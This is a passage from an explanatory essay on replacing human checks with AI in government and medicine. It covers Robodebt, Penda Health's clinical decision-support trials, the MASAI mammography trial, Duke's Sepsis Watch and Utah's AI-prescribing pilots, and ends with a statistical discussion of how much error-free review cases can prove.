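However, replacing officials with copies of one model could remove the advantage of having several people who might object. Even if each of 20 officials had only a 5% chance of reporting an unlawful scheme, the chance that at least one would report it is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming they decide independently. Officials aren't fully independent, since they share managers and an office culture, but 20 copies of the same model with the same instructions are likely to all report the scheme or all fail to. A model that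 reliably recognised the problem would do better than the officials, but nobody has tested whether one would have recognised Robodebt.

Law-following agents would also have trouble when the law is in doubt. The Australian departments had conflicting views on averaging, and an agent would have had to decide which view to follow. In the Netherlands, an agent that followed the highest court's interpretation at the time would have kept demanding full repayment. Palmen's objection was valuable partly because she didn't treat the existing practice as settled.

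The objections did leave a record, which later helped the inquiries establish who had known what. A government could keep some of that benefit by sending every refusal by an agent to an ombudsman or auditor as well as to the manager who gave the order. It would also have to require a reply, because most of the objections people raised in both scandals failed.

### An alert during the consultation

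Clinics and hospitals have tested automated advice much more carefully, and several changed how the tool fitted into their work as a result. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a year's internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI language model to look for errors in the electronic record and advise the clinician, who makes every decision.

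The first version of Penda's check ran when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when a patient was sent to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next and found it awkward to change course. The final version runs whenever the clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and the clinician must read a red alert before continuing. Clinicians who had been writing their notes after the patient left to collect medicine had to start writing them during the visit.

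| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, and feedback on each clinician's response to alerts | No additional incentives |
| Main measure | Doctors' ratings of the visit record | Treatment failure within 14 days |
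| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% failed with the tool and 2.0% without, no significant difference |

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first study. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with the tool also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

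Installing the tool made little difference at first. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left the problem unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who couldn't. (Penda could compare the two because the software also ran silently for the control group.) Treatment errors fell by only 4% that month, which could easily be chance. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate of unresolved problems fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. Several things changed at once, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the coaching.

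OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it. The raters also judged visits from the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more can make a visit look better without changing the care. In calls to patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, looked at patients' health directly. It again randomised clinicians and found better records but no clear benefit to patients. Slightly more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure, but the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic contributing 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. After adjustment for the clinic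 and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit but may have a small one.

Experts also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Failing to follow good advice was therefore probably a more common problem here than automation bias.

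### One radiologist instead of two

The MASAI trial tested the removal of a human check from Swedish breast screening, in which two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each one a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas. A person still looked at every mammogram, but Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

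The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and followed them for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. These are the cancers that screening would be most likely to miss if a check were removed. The detection rates in the first row come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

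| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a normal result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers with the new method and 93 with the old one, a difference that headlines reported as a 12% reduction. This difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result just met that standard. This is good evidence that the hospitals could drop the second reading for most women without missing many more cancers.

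The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found about 74 more cancers than the standard method, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Some of the remaining 63 would presumably have appeared after the two years, in which case finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused any trouble, so some women may have had treatment they didn't need. Longer follow-up would help distinguish between these groups.

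Robodebt and MASAI both saved labour by removing a person from part of the work. In MASAI, the Swedish hospitals removed the second reader for the scans least likely to show cancer, kept the first reader for every scan, and waited two years to count the cancers the new method had missed. Under Robodebt, the Australian department removed the human check from every file and relied on the people it had accused of owing money to find the errors.

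### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch work

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the patient's chances. In November 2018 Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning system that estimates which emergency patients are developing sepsis. Staff had tended to ignore an earlier automated warning system, so Duke had experienced nurses from the hospital's rapid response team monitor the new system instead of sending its alerts straight to the doctors. The nurses watched the scores on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctor about patients at high risk, and the doctor decided what to do.

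Elish, who had coined the term "moral crumple zone", studied the system with Elizabeth Anne Watkins. Their *Repairing Innovation* (2020) describes how much nurses did besides pass on a score. Before calling a doctor, nurses read the patient's chart so they could answer questions the software couldn't. They learned when a doctor was likely to be too busy to listen. They also had to find a tactful way to tell a doctor about a patient only the doctor had seen, which reversed the usual order of authority.

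Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", because the nurses were fixing disruptions that the system had caused in how people worked together. Nobody had planned for this work. A hospital that bought the same software and sent the scores to doctors by text message might get much worse results, and would probably blame the model. A manager at Duke who saw only a nurse, a tablet and a phone might conclude that an automatic message could do her job. The study relies on interviews and observation, so it can't show how many patients the system saved.

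### Utah's staged approach

All three clinical tools left the decision with a person, but in October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and upload photos of their face. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from pre-approved topical treatments and does not treat severe acne or anyone under 18.

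Supervision loosens as the number of patients grows, an arrangement often called staged autonomy.

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. The system then issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. This stage ends with the 500th patient according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* has it covering roughly 500 more.
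3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

Patients also have weekly check-ins, and the system refers those who aren't improving to a clinician. Nolla sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has treated and what happened to them. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and the system may count as a medical device that needs federal approval.

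Utah had already met resistance over an earlier pilot. In January 2026 it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The state replied within a day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

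The board's objection was handled much better than those in Australia, at least procedurally. It was public, the state had to answer it, and board members helped develop the Nolla pilot. Doctronic's results are less informative. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI generally agreed with physicians during the first five months, but the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent review.

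### What 100 clean cases can prove

Suppose the physician finds no errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the first 100 patients might have been lucky. If the system makes errors at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n representative cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. At any higher error rate, such a clean run would occur less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

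| Cases reviewed, with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Utah's thresholds are reasonable for common mistakes in treating acne. The Doctronic pilot involves more serious drugs and has larger review stages. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% after the first stage and 0.24% after the second.

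A clean record is unlikely, however. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, a physician would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions. If all four were errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 9%. Some would probably be differences of opinion, so the pilot needs a definition of an error written before anyone sees the results.

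This test misses most rare harms. If the system seriously harms one patient in 2,000, there is a 78% chance (0.9995⁵⁰⁰) that it harms none of the first 500. After 100,000 patients, it would have harmed about 50. Agweyu and colleagues had the same difficulty at Penda, where they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

The rule of three also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If a physician catches only half of them, finding no errors in 100 cases gives an upper bound of 6% on the error rate, not 3%. Some harms, such as an allergic reaction a week later, can't be seen at the time of review, so Nolla's weekly check-ins matter. In the first stage the physician also sees the AI's choice before approving it, which makes automation bias more likely. A stricter test would have the physician choose a treatment before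 seeing the AI's.

The 500 cases must also resemble later ones. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13. A clean record among adults who volunteered for a new app would be weak evidence of how it would perform with 13-year-olds, so each new group of patients should start at the first stage.

A new model should also restart the count. If Nolla changed the underlying model after the 400th patient, only 100 of its first 500 cases would have involved the new one, and the upper bound on the error rate would return to 3%. The company could quickly recover some of that evidence by running the new model on the earlier patients' photographs and answers, then asking a physician to review each prescription that changed.

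The weekly sample is the main protection against a fault that appears later. Suppose the physician reviews 20 prescriptions a week out of 1,000, and an update introduces an error that affects 1% of patients. A week's sample has an 18% chance of including at least one error, so it would take five or six weeks on average to find the first. By then the system would have given more than 50 patients the wrong treatment. Doubling the sample for a month after every update would reduce that number with little extra work. The company needs to decide in advance how many errors would return the programme to the previous stage, because it will be under pressure to dismiss the first few as exceptions.

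### A government trial of agents

Governments have published much less about agents than about other kinds of AI. Britain's public trials of GOV.UK Chat involved more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), but that assistant answers questions about tax, benefits and visas and doesn't decide claims.

In August 2025, Singapore's government opened a controlled test environment, the AI Agents Sandbox, and spent four months testing AI agents on real public-sector tasks with Google. One of the three main uses was quality assurance testing. The results came out in May 2026, and Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI agents sandbox reveals efficiency gains but also significant risks* reports that the agents could save meaningful amounts of work but also brought security vulnerabilities and data protection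 and privacy problems.

That is a sensible place to start, because an agency can usually repeat a failed test without harming a member of the public. For the same reason, success there is weak evidence that an agent could decide benefit claims. Google, which sells agents, also helped to run the trial and write the report.

An agency that wanted better evidence could copy the silent mode that Penda used for its control group. The agent would record a decision on each claim while officials kept deciding the claims themselves, so nobody would lose a benefit because of the agent's mistakes. Reviewers who didn't know which decision came from the agent could then examine the cases where the agent and the official disagreed, and a random sample of those where they agreed. The reviewers should also judge the reasons the agent would have given, since a claimant can't contest a decision without them.
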